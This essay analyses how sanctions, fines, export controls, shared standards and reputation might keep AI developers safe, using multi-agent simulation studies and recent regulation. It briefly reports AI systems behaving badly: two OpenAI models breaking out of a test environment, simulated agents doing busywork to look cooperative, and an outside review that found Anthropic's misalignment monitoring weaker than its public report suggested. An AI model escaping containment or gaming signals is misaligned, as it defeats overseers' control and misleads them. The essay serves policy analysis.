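The researchers chose how many points the punisher and the target lose, so a finding that punishment works may depend on how little the punisher loses. When a fine took 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target, a single agent that disliked seeing others ahead could police the group of five in Harvest, but Hughes and colleagues found that the group lost a huge part of its harvest to fines. Each fine destroys 51 points, more than the 45 apples that the four-site patch in the earlier example would have produced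 over 900 steps. Fines benefit a group only if the threat of a fine prevents many more offenses than agents actually punish.

Sanctioning also faces what economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing agents who take too many apples protects the orchard for everyone, but only the punisher bears the burden. An agent can therefore restrain its own harvest and still free-ride by leaving the punishing to others, just as a first-order free rider leaves the restraint to others.

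In the four-site patch, for example, the discounted future harvest is worth about one apple to each of five agents. Suppose a well-timed fine would save the patch. If imposing the fine reduces the punisher's reward by 1, the punisher only breaks even, while the other agents that benefit each gain an apple without giving up any reward. If it reduces the punisher's reward by 4, the punisher has a net loss of 3. Each agent therefore does better if another agent imposes the fine, so the patch may go bare even though a fine could have saved it.

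### Agents that punish only for profit

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether self-interested agents would learn to punish at a loss. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, an agent could be punished by the partner it had just played (direct punishment) or by an agent that was not involved (third-party punishment). An agent that punished a defector received a refund of 7 in one version of the game, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net profit of 2.

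When punishing defectors meant a loss, agents did not learn to do it and no population became cooperative. It did not help to give agents public reputations that rose when they punished a defector, and to let them choose partners by reputation. This is a little surprising, since one proposed solution to the second-order problem is that punishers gain a good reputation and better partners. Being shunned may have hurt agents too little in this game, since an agent that nobody chose still played ten rounds with a partner it had picked, which could not refuse.

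When punishing defectors paid, every population learned to cooperate. The kind of punishment still made a difference:

- Direct punishment started badly. For about the first 140 episodes agents often punished cooperators, and cooperation took hold only around episode 350. These populations ended with slightly less cooperation than the others but the highest total reward.
- Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, and sooner, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators.
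- Both together produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes, and the lowest total reward, because agents had twice as many chances to punish someone who did not deserve it.

Agents also punished less as defectors became rare, because they had fewer profitable targets. In populations with direct punishment, this let a little defection survive.

The sanctions depended on the game, not the players, to pay the bounty and to decide, without error, who counted as a defector. A state can do something similar for companies. Taxpayers fund the regulator's staff, so no company has to pay to discipline its rivals. It is harder to see who would pay a state to punish another state. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe two alternatives. One is to punish those who fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on. The other is for members to pay into an enforcement fund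 before play begins, which exposes free riders before anyone offends. States could in principle do this by financing a common inspectorate.

### Sanctions that take away speed

In a race for a large prize, a developer's speed matters much more than its income along the way. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues therefore added sanctions on speed to their 2019 race model. Besides developers that always play Safe or always play Unsafe, the population now includes punishers. A punisher always plays Safe, and after a rival plays Unsafe, it slows that rival down, losing some of its own speed. It might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate.

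Without punishers, Safe conduct spreads only if the setback risk p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of Unsafe development. Suppose a punisher reduces its own speed and its rival's by the same amount, δ. For a large prize and a long race, the condition for punishers to have the advantage over Unsafe developers works out at roughly

p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2δ)

With s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 with no sanction to 0.60 with δ = 1 and 0.33 with δ = 1.5. At δ = 1.5, neither a punisher nor an Unsafe developer makes any progress when they race each other, so the race never ends. The punisher gets nothing from this race, but the Unsafe developer no longer does well either, and the punisher does well against other Safe developers.

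A sanction can work even if it slows the punisher as much as its target. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the target much more than the punisher. This is encouraging for anyone who expects sanctions on AI developers to also harm those who impose them, but it depends on the prize being so large that almost nothing matters except speed.

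Second-order free riding appears here too. When everyone is Safe, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as Safe developers that never punish. These non-punishers can therefore become common by chance, and Unsafe developers then take over again. The population cycles in this way in the range of risks where there is a dilemma.

Sanctions can also make developers worse off. Below p = 0.33, developers earn more if they all play Unsafe, but if punishers give up little and punishment is very effective, punishers take over and everyone earns less. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The model leaves out people outside the race, but it shows that a group can successfully enforce a rule that isn't worth enforcing.

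Han and colleagues compare sanctions with rewards, where a Safe developer gives up some of its own speed to make another Safe developer faster. Rewards never suppressed Unsafe development at low risk. At intermediate risk they usually worked less well than sanctions, except when developers gave up a lot of speed and the effect was large relative to the speed given up, such as giving up 1.5 units to add 3 to a partner's speed. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that sanctions may be stronger once the risk is clearly high.

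All of this assumes that only Safe developers sanction, and only in response to Unsafe conduct. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might slow a competitor for worse reasons, for instance by launching a cyberattack to get ahead. A sanction used that way is much like the time-out beam.

### How large a fine would stop a racer?

The payoffs of the two-company game, as Pham and colleagues give them, make it possible to put a figure on deterrence. The following calculations are new, and use payoffs for companies that are always Safe or always Unsafe. At a setback risk of 0.3 the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

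| At p = 0.3 | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total if Unsafe | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| Expected total if Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Expected fine needed to deter | 26.1 | 42.2 |

An expected fine above about 26 is enough to keep a company Safe if its rival is Safe. Above about 42, Safe is best whatever the rival does. Between those values, the fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

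The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If an authority detects Unsafe conduct half the time, the actual fines must be about 52 and 84. The larger fine is nearly all of the 85 that a company expects from racing alone. It is needed when both companies are Unsafe, but it is more than either could then pay, because each ends with an average of 68 if it escapes a setback and nothing if it does not.

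Suppose instead the authority takes everything from a company it catches. A detection rate of about 31% is then enough to deter a company whose rival is Safe, but the rate has to be about 89% if the rival is Unsafe. An authority with a detection rate between these two could therefore protect existing restraint but not stop a race that has begun. Larger fines stop helping beyond a certain point, after which only better detection increases deterrence.

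Small violations take larger fines to deter. A company that plays Unsafe in one round of nine and beats a Safe rival by half a step has a setback risk of only about 3%. It expects about 107, which is 48 more than if it had stayed Safe, so the expected fine for that one round has to be nearly twice the fine for being Unsafe throughout. Where narrow leads are valuable, a regulator who scales fines to the number of violations would set the smaller fine for the company that needs the larger one.

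### Legal penalties

European law has the clearest counterpart of a penalty. Since August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, access the models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and refusing a request for information is itself an offense, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

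In the two-company game, a fine of 3% of turnover would be much too small to deter unsafe development. An Unsafe company that beats a Safe rival and escapes a setback takes in 121.6 on average, including the prize. Three percent of that is 3.6, which even with certain detection is only about a seventh of the expected fine needed. The game's prize is an assumption, and a company with less at stake might well take a 3% fine seriously. But a cap tied to turnover is a weaker deterrent the more a company expects to gain from finishing first, compared with what it earns now.

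US state law is weaker still. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as signed in September 2025, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs them at most 0.2% of revenue. Such a law probably influences developers more through publicity, or through managers' wish not to break it, than through the fines.

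The EU's power to take a model off the market may matter more than its fines. This exclusion is tied to a rule, so a company can avoid it by complying. But a developer that loses its European customers can still develop models elsewhere.

Detection looks like the weak point. The Commission's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU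 had learned of this from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A regulator that relies on offenders to report themselves is far from having a 50% chance of detecting violations, let alone an 89% chance.

The authority must also be willing to use its powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to be lenient with its own developers, because a fine that slows them helps its rivals. The EU has less to lose, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. For the same reason, those developers may find it easier to treat European rules as a cost of entering one market.

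### Customers and staff who leave

Customers who know a company is careless can punish it by switching to a rival. They lose little by switching when the rival's product is nearly as good, so second-order free riding is less of a problem than it is among agents that punish by firing a beam.

A boycott would still fail in the two-company game at a risk of 0.3, even if every customer left an Unsafe company and it earned nothing until the race ended. Against a Safe rival, the Unsafe company would still expect 70, from its 70% chance of keeping the prize, while staying Safe would bring only 59. If the rival is also Unsafe and has lost its customers, being Unsafe brings 35, compared with 27 for being Safe and having the whole market. Similarly, Han and colleagues' results did not change when Unsafe developers sometimes lost a round's income, because income hardly matters in a race for a large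 prize.

Staff are in a better position to impose sanctions. The purpose of Unsafe conduct is to go faster, and a company slows down when skilled people leave. If enough of them left to make an Unsafe company slower than a careful rival, it would have little reason to be Unsafe. Staff can also see conduct that customers and regulators cannot.

An employee who quits loses a salary and perhaps shares, and one resignation rarely slows a large company. Each unhappy employee therefore has a reason to leave resigning to others, just as agents in commons games have a reason to leave fining to others. Those who resign may also join another developer and speed it up. Resignation seems most plausible as a sanction where a few people are very hard to replace, or where many employees act together.

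### Are chip export controls a punishment?

Export controls have a large effect on the speed of AI development because training and running advanced AI takes many specialized chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent time on them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

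Whether these chip controls are a penalty or an exclusion depends on what the target could do to avoid them. They apply to a data center based on the nationality of the companies it supplies, so a Chinese developer would remain restricted even if it adopted every known precaution, and an American developer would keep its chips even if it abandoned them all. The controls may serve good purposes, including military ones, but they do not reward safe conduct or punish unsafe conduct. They correspond to the time-out beam in the orchard game.

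That comparison does not settle whether they help. The beam gave nobody a lesson in restraint either, and it saved the orchard. It worked by reducing the number of harvesters, and fewer developers could also make a race safer. The two-company game and its extension to more companies show how much. The table gives the setback risk above which no company gains by racing while the others are Safe:

| Companies in the race | Setback risk needed |
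|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.07 |

In the orchard game, each agent removed from play reduces the pressure on the apples. In an AI race, most of the benefit of exclusion comes from removing the last rival. Excluding one company out of five changes little, and the several leading developers in the United States would keep racing one another even if every Chinese company dropped out.

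### Does exclusion slow the race or speed it up?

Controls can slow the companies they target. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centers.

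The more ambitious argument is that a slower rival gives the leader time to be careful. In the two-company game, this is true only if the rival slows enough. An Unsafe company moves at 1.5 and a Safe one at 1, so controls must cut the rival's speed by more than a third to ensure that a Safe leader stays ahead. The following figures again divide income in proportion to speed and use a setback risk of 0.3. With a 40% cut, a leader facing an Unsafe rival expects about 110 if it is Safe and 86 if it is Unsafe, so it does better by being Safe. With a 20% cut, an Unsafe rival still overtakes a Safe leader. The leader expects about 7 if it is Safe and 84 if it is Unsafe, so it still does better by being Unsafe.

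Even with the larger cut, the rival stays Unsafe. Unsafe development brings in more money, and the rival risks no setback because only winners can suffer one in this game and it cannot win. The leader's extra safety would be worth much less if the rival's accidents could also harm the leader.

Exclusion may also speed up the race. A state that expects to lose its supply of chips has a reason to use them quickly and to spend more on making its own. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap between leader and laggard makes pre-emption less likely but leaves room for subversion, where the laggard races to overtake a leader that has paused. A leader that foresees this may not dare to pause, even if exclusion has gained it the time to do so.

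Hostility also makes other remedies harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and would encourage secrecy. Controls on computing power may add to the secrecy, since a laboratory that has to hide where it gets its computing power will not welcome inspectors. This harm is easy to overlook because it affects agreements that nobody has made yet.

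Controls seem likely to slow the excluded side for at least some years. It is much less clear that they make the leading side more careful, because its members still compete with each other. The case for exclusion as a safety measure is strongest when exclusion is nearly complete, lasts a long time and leaves either one developer or a few that trust each other. These conditions are hard to meet, and an excluded state has every reason to undermine them.

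Governments could get more safety out of the same chip controls by letting foreign developers obtain chips if they accept inspections and keep to agreed precautions. Developers that broke the agreement would lose access, so denial of chips would become a penalty. The penalty would slow them down, and Han and colleagues found that speed is what matters in a race for a large prize. The countries that control the supply would have to apply the same conditions to their own developers, or foreign developers would reasonably conclude that the controls were still meant to keep them behind.

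## Shared standards: how agents learn which conduct to punish

Governments that offer chips in return for precautions must first agree on which precautions to require. Every kind of penalty likewise depends on agreement about what to punish. If some agents in Cleanup penalize those who leave the river and others penalize those who leave the orchard, an agent is penalized whatever it does. The punishment then lowers the group's total reward without giving any agent more reason to clean.

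Fines deter a company through the difference between the fine it expects for Unsafe conduct and the fine it expects for Safe conduct. In the two-company game with a setback risk of 0.3, this difference must be about 26 to keep a company Safe when its rival is Safe. An authority that never makes mistakes can set the fine at about 26. If it fines three in four Unsafe companies but also one in four Safe ones, perhaps because its officials disagree about what is safe, the fine must be about 52. If it fines Safe and Unsafe companies equally often, no fine is large enough to deter Unsafe conduct.

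Punishment can also start feuds when group members disagree about what is fair. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, found that even uninvolved people hold clear but conflicting views about what each member of a group should fairly contribute. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, created such a conflict by letting some group members benefit more than others from a public good. Punishment was then much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud. AI developers have similar disagreements. Some regard publishing a model's weights as reckless, while others see it as a safeguard against concentrated power and would probably take a sanction for it as an attack.

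It helps if people can agree on the rule beforehand. In an experiment the economist Ernst Fehr helped run, participants could choose between institutions. They moved towards two that worked about equally well: punishment by peers who had a chance to agree on a norm, and punishment by an elected judge.

### An agent that learns what its group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tried to get agents to converge on a rule without a judge or a discussion. Their agent works as follows:

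1. Every sanction is public. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the simulator records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All agents receive these records.
2. Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire.
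3. An agent that fires when its classifier puts this probability at 50% or more gets a bonus. If it fires when the probability is lower, it pays a penalty, in most experiments twice the size of the bonus. Holding fire earns nothing either way.
4. The agent learns to maximize its game reward plus these bonuses and penalties. Since being hit is costly, it also learns to avoid whatever the others punish.

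Nobody tells the agents which conduct is wrong. At first they punish more or less at random, and the classifiers learn whatever weak pattern those punishments happen to have. The bonus then strengthens the pattern and makes it easier to learn, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Because the bonus gives the agents a built-in motive to punish offenders, which companies lack, it also removes the second-order free-rider problem by assumption.

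Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agent in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share an orchard of red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster the more of the orchard it covers, so the group does best to plant only one. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which agents have to focus on cleaning the same kind. In both games an agent's color shows the last work it did, and agents that have only been eating turn grey.

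The comparison groups had the same learning algorithm and beam, but no bonus for punishing the same conduct as the rest of the group. Groups with the bonus earned more on average in both games, even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment. They fired the beam about as often as the others in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game. Since they did not punish less, the gain came from hitting the right offenders more reliably.

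Two further tests in the cleaning game show what the result depended on. When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, they still did better than the comparison groups, but not as well as with public sanctions. The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a certain point, because otherwise the group's return rose early and then quickly fell. They could not establish why, but one possibility is that once an offense has died out, the classifiers get no more examples of it and lose the ability to recognize it.

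### When a group settles on a bad rule

Nothing in this process favors good rules. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue berries early and punish those who don't help, the group can settle on blue, which no agent prefers, and some groups did. A rough calculation from the rules of the game gives the resulting loss, assuming that agents eat whatever grows and ignoring time spent planting and punishing.

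| Orchard | Berries grown, relative to a single-color orchard | Average points per berry | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each color | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red or all green | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A norm of planting blue berries is more than twice as good as no norm, but a third worse than a norm of planting red or green ones. It is also hard for agents to abandon, because one that plants red in a mostly blue orchard gets few red berries and is punished. Similarly, a mediocre safety standard could be better than none, but just as hard to replace.

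People sometimes enforce norms that make their group worse off. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) put people in groups of four and let them contribute to a fund that paid back only 80 cents per dollar, so the group did best if nobody contributed. Participants who could punish one another earned less than those who could not, and contributed an average of 3.4 units per round compared with 0.7. When the researchers showed the rules to other people, more than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. The raters may have been applying a norm that makes sense in ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. Developers could similarly keep enforcing a precaution that looks responsible after it has stopped reducing risk.

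### Practice on a pointless rule

A rule with no direct benefit can still be useful. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, had agents forage for 24 types of berry, worth 4 points each. One type was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, any further berries were worth only 1 point. Berries were plentiful, so the agents were not competing for a commons. The agents struggled to connect the poison with its delayed effect, and without a rule they never learned to avoid it.

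In a second condition, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed color in the eyes of the others, though it could not see the mark itself. The payoffs for hitting an agent with the beam were:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | 35 | −55 |

In a third condition, a harmless berry was taboo as well. This is the silly rule.

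Agents learned to punish before they learned to comply, because they could learn little from punishment while it was rare. Agents with two taboos punished more at first than agents with one. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many types were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that chasing and hitting an offender is the same task whatever the offense, so practice on one rule carries over to another, whereas agents have to learn to recognize each forbidden berry separately. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), adds that some groups with only the useful rule relapsed into hitting innocent agents, while groups with both rules did not.

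Every correct punishment reduced the group's total reward by 20 points, as much as five healthy berries added, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry protected nobody directly. The silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the gain was statistically significant in the third and fourth, and it later disappeared.

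The simulator also set the taboo, marked offenders without error and rewarded agents for punishing them. The experiment therefore shows how agents become good at enforcing a rule, but not how they would agree on one.

### Do AI developers share a standard?

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which say what dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework, and California's SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking theirs. The same conduct can therefore be an offense for one company and allowed for another, and a company can violate fewer commitments if it makes fewer. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is similar to starting Safe and then copying the rival, and it requires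 some agreement about which safeguards are comparable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it asks every signatory for a safety framework, a report on each model and notice of serious incidents. The code roughly resembles the list of taboos in Köster's experiment, because an authority supplies the rule and it doesn't have to emerge by chance. The match is incomplete because Meta declined to sign and the code leaves companies considerable freedom to define how much risk is acceptable, which is the part of the standard that matters most in a race.

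Developers also face several institutions that set rules at once. In *Normative Modules* (2024), an agent built on a language model learned to disregard an institution when enough of the agents around it did. Developers may well do the same, in which case a code's influence will depend less on who signs it than on whether the leading companies obey it.

Common evaluations would serve the same purpose as the colors that show what an agent has been doing in the berry game. If every developer ran the same tests under the same conditions, outsiders could compare the results instead of judging each company by tests it chose itself. But such signals can also distort behavior. In an early version of the game, agents in a well-planted orchard had little left to plant, so they turned grey when they ate and looked like free riders. They learned to recolor berries rapidly to avoid this, and Vinitsky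 and colleagues had to change the rules to stop the busywork. A developer that tunes its model to a standard test, or runs tests mainly to have something to publish, is likewise acting to improve how it appears.

### Are violations visible enough to teach a norm?

A sanction informs everyone who hears about it, as well as the party it hits. This point is central to the account of sanctions in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). In Vinitsky's simulation, 16 agents could generate up to 1,600 opportunities to punish in 100 steps, and their classifiers trained on such data for at least 50 million steps. Known breaches of AI safety commitments are rare by comparison, and many are disputed, so AI developers produce far fewer sanctions to learn from.

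Companies need far fewer examples than agents do, because a written code tells them what the offense is. The code also doesn't change when violations become rare, so there is no need to freeze a classifier. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) distinguishes learning what a norm requires from having a motive to comply. Developers mostly lack evidence about the second, namely whether anyone will act if a rival breaks the rule.

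Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a model, and published the documentation some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. No penalty followed. In Vinitsky's model, declining to punish counts as approval, so agents learn from an unpunished violation that the conduct is acceptable.

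European enforcement could supply better lessons if it were public. Under the code, companies send their model reports and incident notices to the AI Office, and they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with the risk. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details away from attackers. But a warning that stays between the Office and one company teaches the others nothing, and even Vinitsky's agents with private sanctions could see what happened nearby. The Office could name the offense and the penalty while withholding the technical details. (Publicity might do less for AI agents: Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, found that language models learn something from sanctions on themselves but struggle to learn from sanctions on others.)

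### Does pointless compliance work help or hurt enforcement?

Some safety rules require things that may not directly improve safety, such as filing a form on time. Apart from the practice it provides, the best argument for enforcing these rules is that it shows whether others will still punish violations. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) simulated groups of 100 agents who stay only if they believe enough of the others will punish violations. Under an important rule, a victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim has nothing at stake, but everyone still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. When silly rules took few points from agents, groups with many of them were better at surviving periods when members wrongly lost confidence that others would punish violations. These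 groups also broke up sooner when there really were too few punishers, because members noticed earlier.

For AI, this suggests including some duties that are easy to check, such as publishing a document on the day of release. If companies skip these duties without consequence, everyone learns early that the harder rules are probably not enforced either. That helps a government decide whether to rely on the rules, but it may also encourage a cautious developer to give up on them. The practice effect is also most plausible for a new enforcer such as the AI Office, which could try out its procedures on a simple case before it has to judge a dangerous model.

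The best evidence on the other side comes from the same simulations. Punishers give up a small fraction of a point in every interaction to show that they will punish. When they gave up 0.02 points each time, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest lasted. If 95% of interactions concern silly rules, only one in 20 concerns an important rule, and a punisher loses 0.40 points over those 20. It is the victim only half the time, so the important interaction brings it at most half a point on average. Showing that they will punish therefore uses up nearly all the benefit of having rules. At 0.0005 points per interaction, a punisher loses only 0.01 points over the same 20.

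Real enforcement looks closer to the case where punishing uses up resources. Köster's agents earned a net reward for every correct punishment, so they always had an incentive to keep punishing. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and time spent on late forms leaves less for evaluating models. Practice on minor rules also carries over less to important ones. Köster's agents punished offenders in the same way for either berry, whereas checking that a document exists is poor training for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Köster's agents also couldn't tell which taboo was silly, but companies can often tell which duties are pointless and use each one to argue against the rest.

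The argument for practising enforcement therefore seems to hold for a few duties that take little effort to meet, that anyone can check, and that exercise the procedures a serious case would need, such as demanding documents, inspecting a model and announcing a penalty. It is much weaker for long reports that few people read, which take time from the staff who would have to enforce the important rules.

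## Reputation: cooperation when contributions can be seen

Enforcement takes staff and time, and a small regulator can pursue few cases. Reputation might reduce the need for enforcement, because a developer that wants others to think well of it has a reason to take precautions before anyone threatens a fine.

A party's reputation is what others, including those who have never dealt with it, believe about its past conduct. In direct reciprocity, two parties deal with each other repeatedly and each responds to how the other treated it, as when a company starts by playing Safe and then copies its rival's last move. With reputation, third parties can respond too, so a customer can avoid a developer that endangered somebody else.

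### An agent that dislikes falling below the average

McKee and colleagues built a concern for reputation into agents that play Cleanup, as an intrinsic reward:

r(intrinsic) = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c measures the agent's recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. An agent that cleans less than average loses α times the shortfall, and one that cleans more loses β times the excess. Each agent had an α between 2.4 and 3.0 and a β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling short was about 15 times the penalty for exceeding the average by the same amount. The larger penalty represents the fear of looking like a poor partner, and the smaller one represents the dislike of being exploited.

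Credit for cleaning fades by 3% per step. Half of it is gone after about 23 steps and 95% after 100, so an agent that cleans early cannot rely on that credit for long.

The intrinsic reward is never positive, and it is zero whenever all five agents clean equally, even if none of them cleans. Because α is larger than β, the reward pushes the group to clean more. Suppose one agent has a c of 10 and the other four have 0, so the average is 2. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, the cleaner loses 1.44 per step, while each of the others loses 5.4 and can reduce that loss by cleaning. Once all five are at 10, an agent whose score drops to 0 loses 21.6 per step.

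### Identifiable and anonymous groups

McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each of two conditions, identifiable and anonymous, and tested them in groups of five. They also had 120 people play in groups of five, for seven two-minute episodes in each condition.

In the identifiable condition, every person had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each group member had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own bar. Agents in the anonymous condition received information about others' cleaning only within nine cells. Agents had the same intrinsic reward in both conditions, so the comparison tests how visibility affects agents whose reward already depends on their standing.

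| Group average per episode | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Collective return | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Identifiability raised the collective return by 78% among agents and 25% among people. (The two populations played with different growth rates and episode lengths, so their scores are not comparable with each other.)

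Both agents and people relied more on taking turns when players were identifiable, though the change among people was small. They could instead have divided the river into territories, with each player responsible for one stretch. A statistical analysis attributes just under half of the gain to turn-taking for agents and under a third for people. The fading credit probably encouraged agents to take turns, since they had to keep going back to the river to stay near the average.

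People said they were more concerned about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8). But players could also fine one another, and giving each player a different color made it easier to fine the right person, so fear of punishment may explain some of the human gain.

### Why a good average is not enough

The identifiable condition provided an exact count of each player's cleaning, measured in the same unit for everyone and attributed to the player who did it. McKee and colleagues also assumed that all group members know which acts improve a reputation. For reputation to work the same way among developers, each developer's safety effort has to be visible, comparable with its rivals' efforts and attributable to it, and the developer has to care how it compares.

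Even if all of this holds, a standard that depends on the group average can drop, because no developer falls behind if they all cut their precautions by the same amount. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its safety policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not it was justified, the change lowered the standard that rivals are compared with.

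### What outsiders can see of a developer's safety work

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Some also publish broader risk reports. The 186-page report Anthropic issued in August 2026 includes some information unfavorable to the company. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had lasted eleven months.

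Disclosures like these are hard to compare across companies because the number of problems a company reports depends on how hard it looks and how much it publishes. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year, finds nine and publishes all nine. Another has 40, finds 20 and publishes four. The second company has four times as many incidents but reports fewer than half as many. In Cleanup, the simulator does the counting, so an agent can't improve its record by looking less hard.

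Ratings make companies easier to compare but have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades leading developers on their safety practices. In July 2025, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The graders relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, so the grades reflect what companies disclose at least as much as what they do.

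Outside reviewers can see more. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

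The reviewers had read the internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or rival who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did not redact anything.

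Reviewers' access has since improved. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

But Anthropic can still redact evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Cleanup does not have this problem, because a player can show the others how much it has cleaned without helping them pick its apples. In AI development, some of the best evidence about a developer's safety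 would also help competitors catch up, so competition reduces visibility as well as the incentive to be careful.

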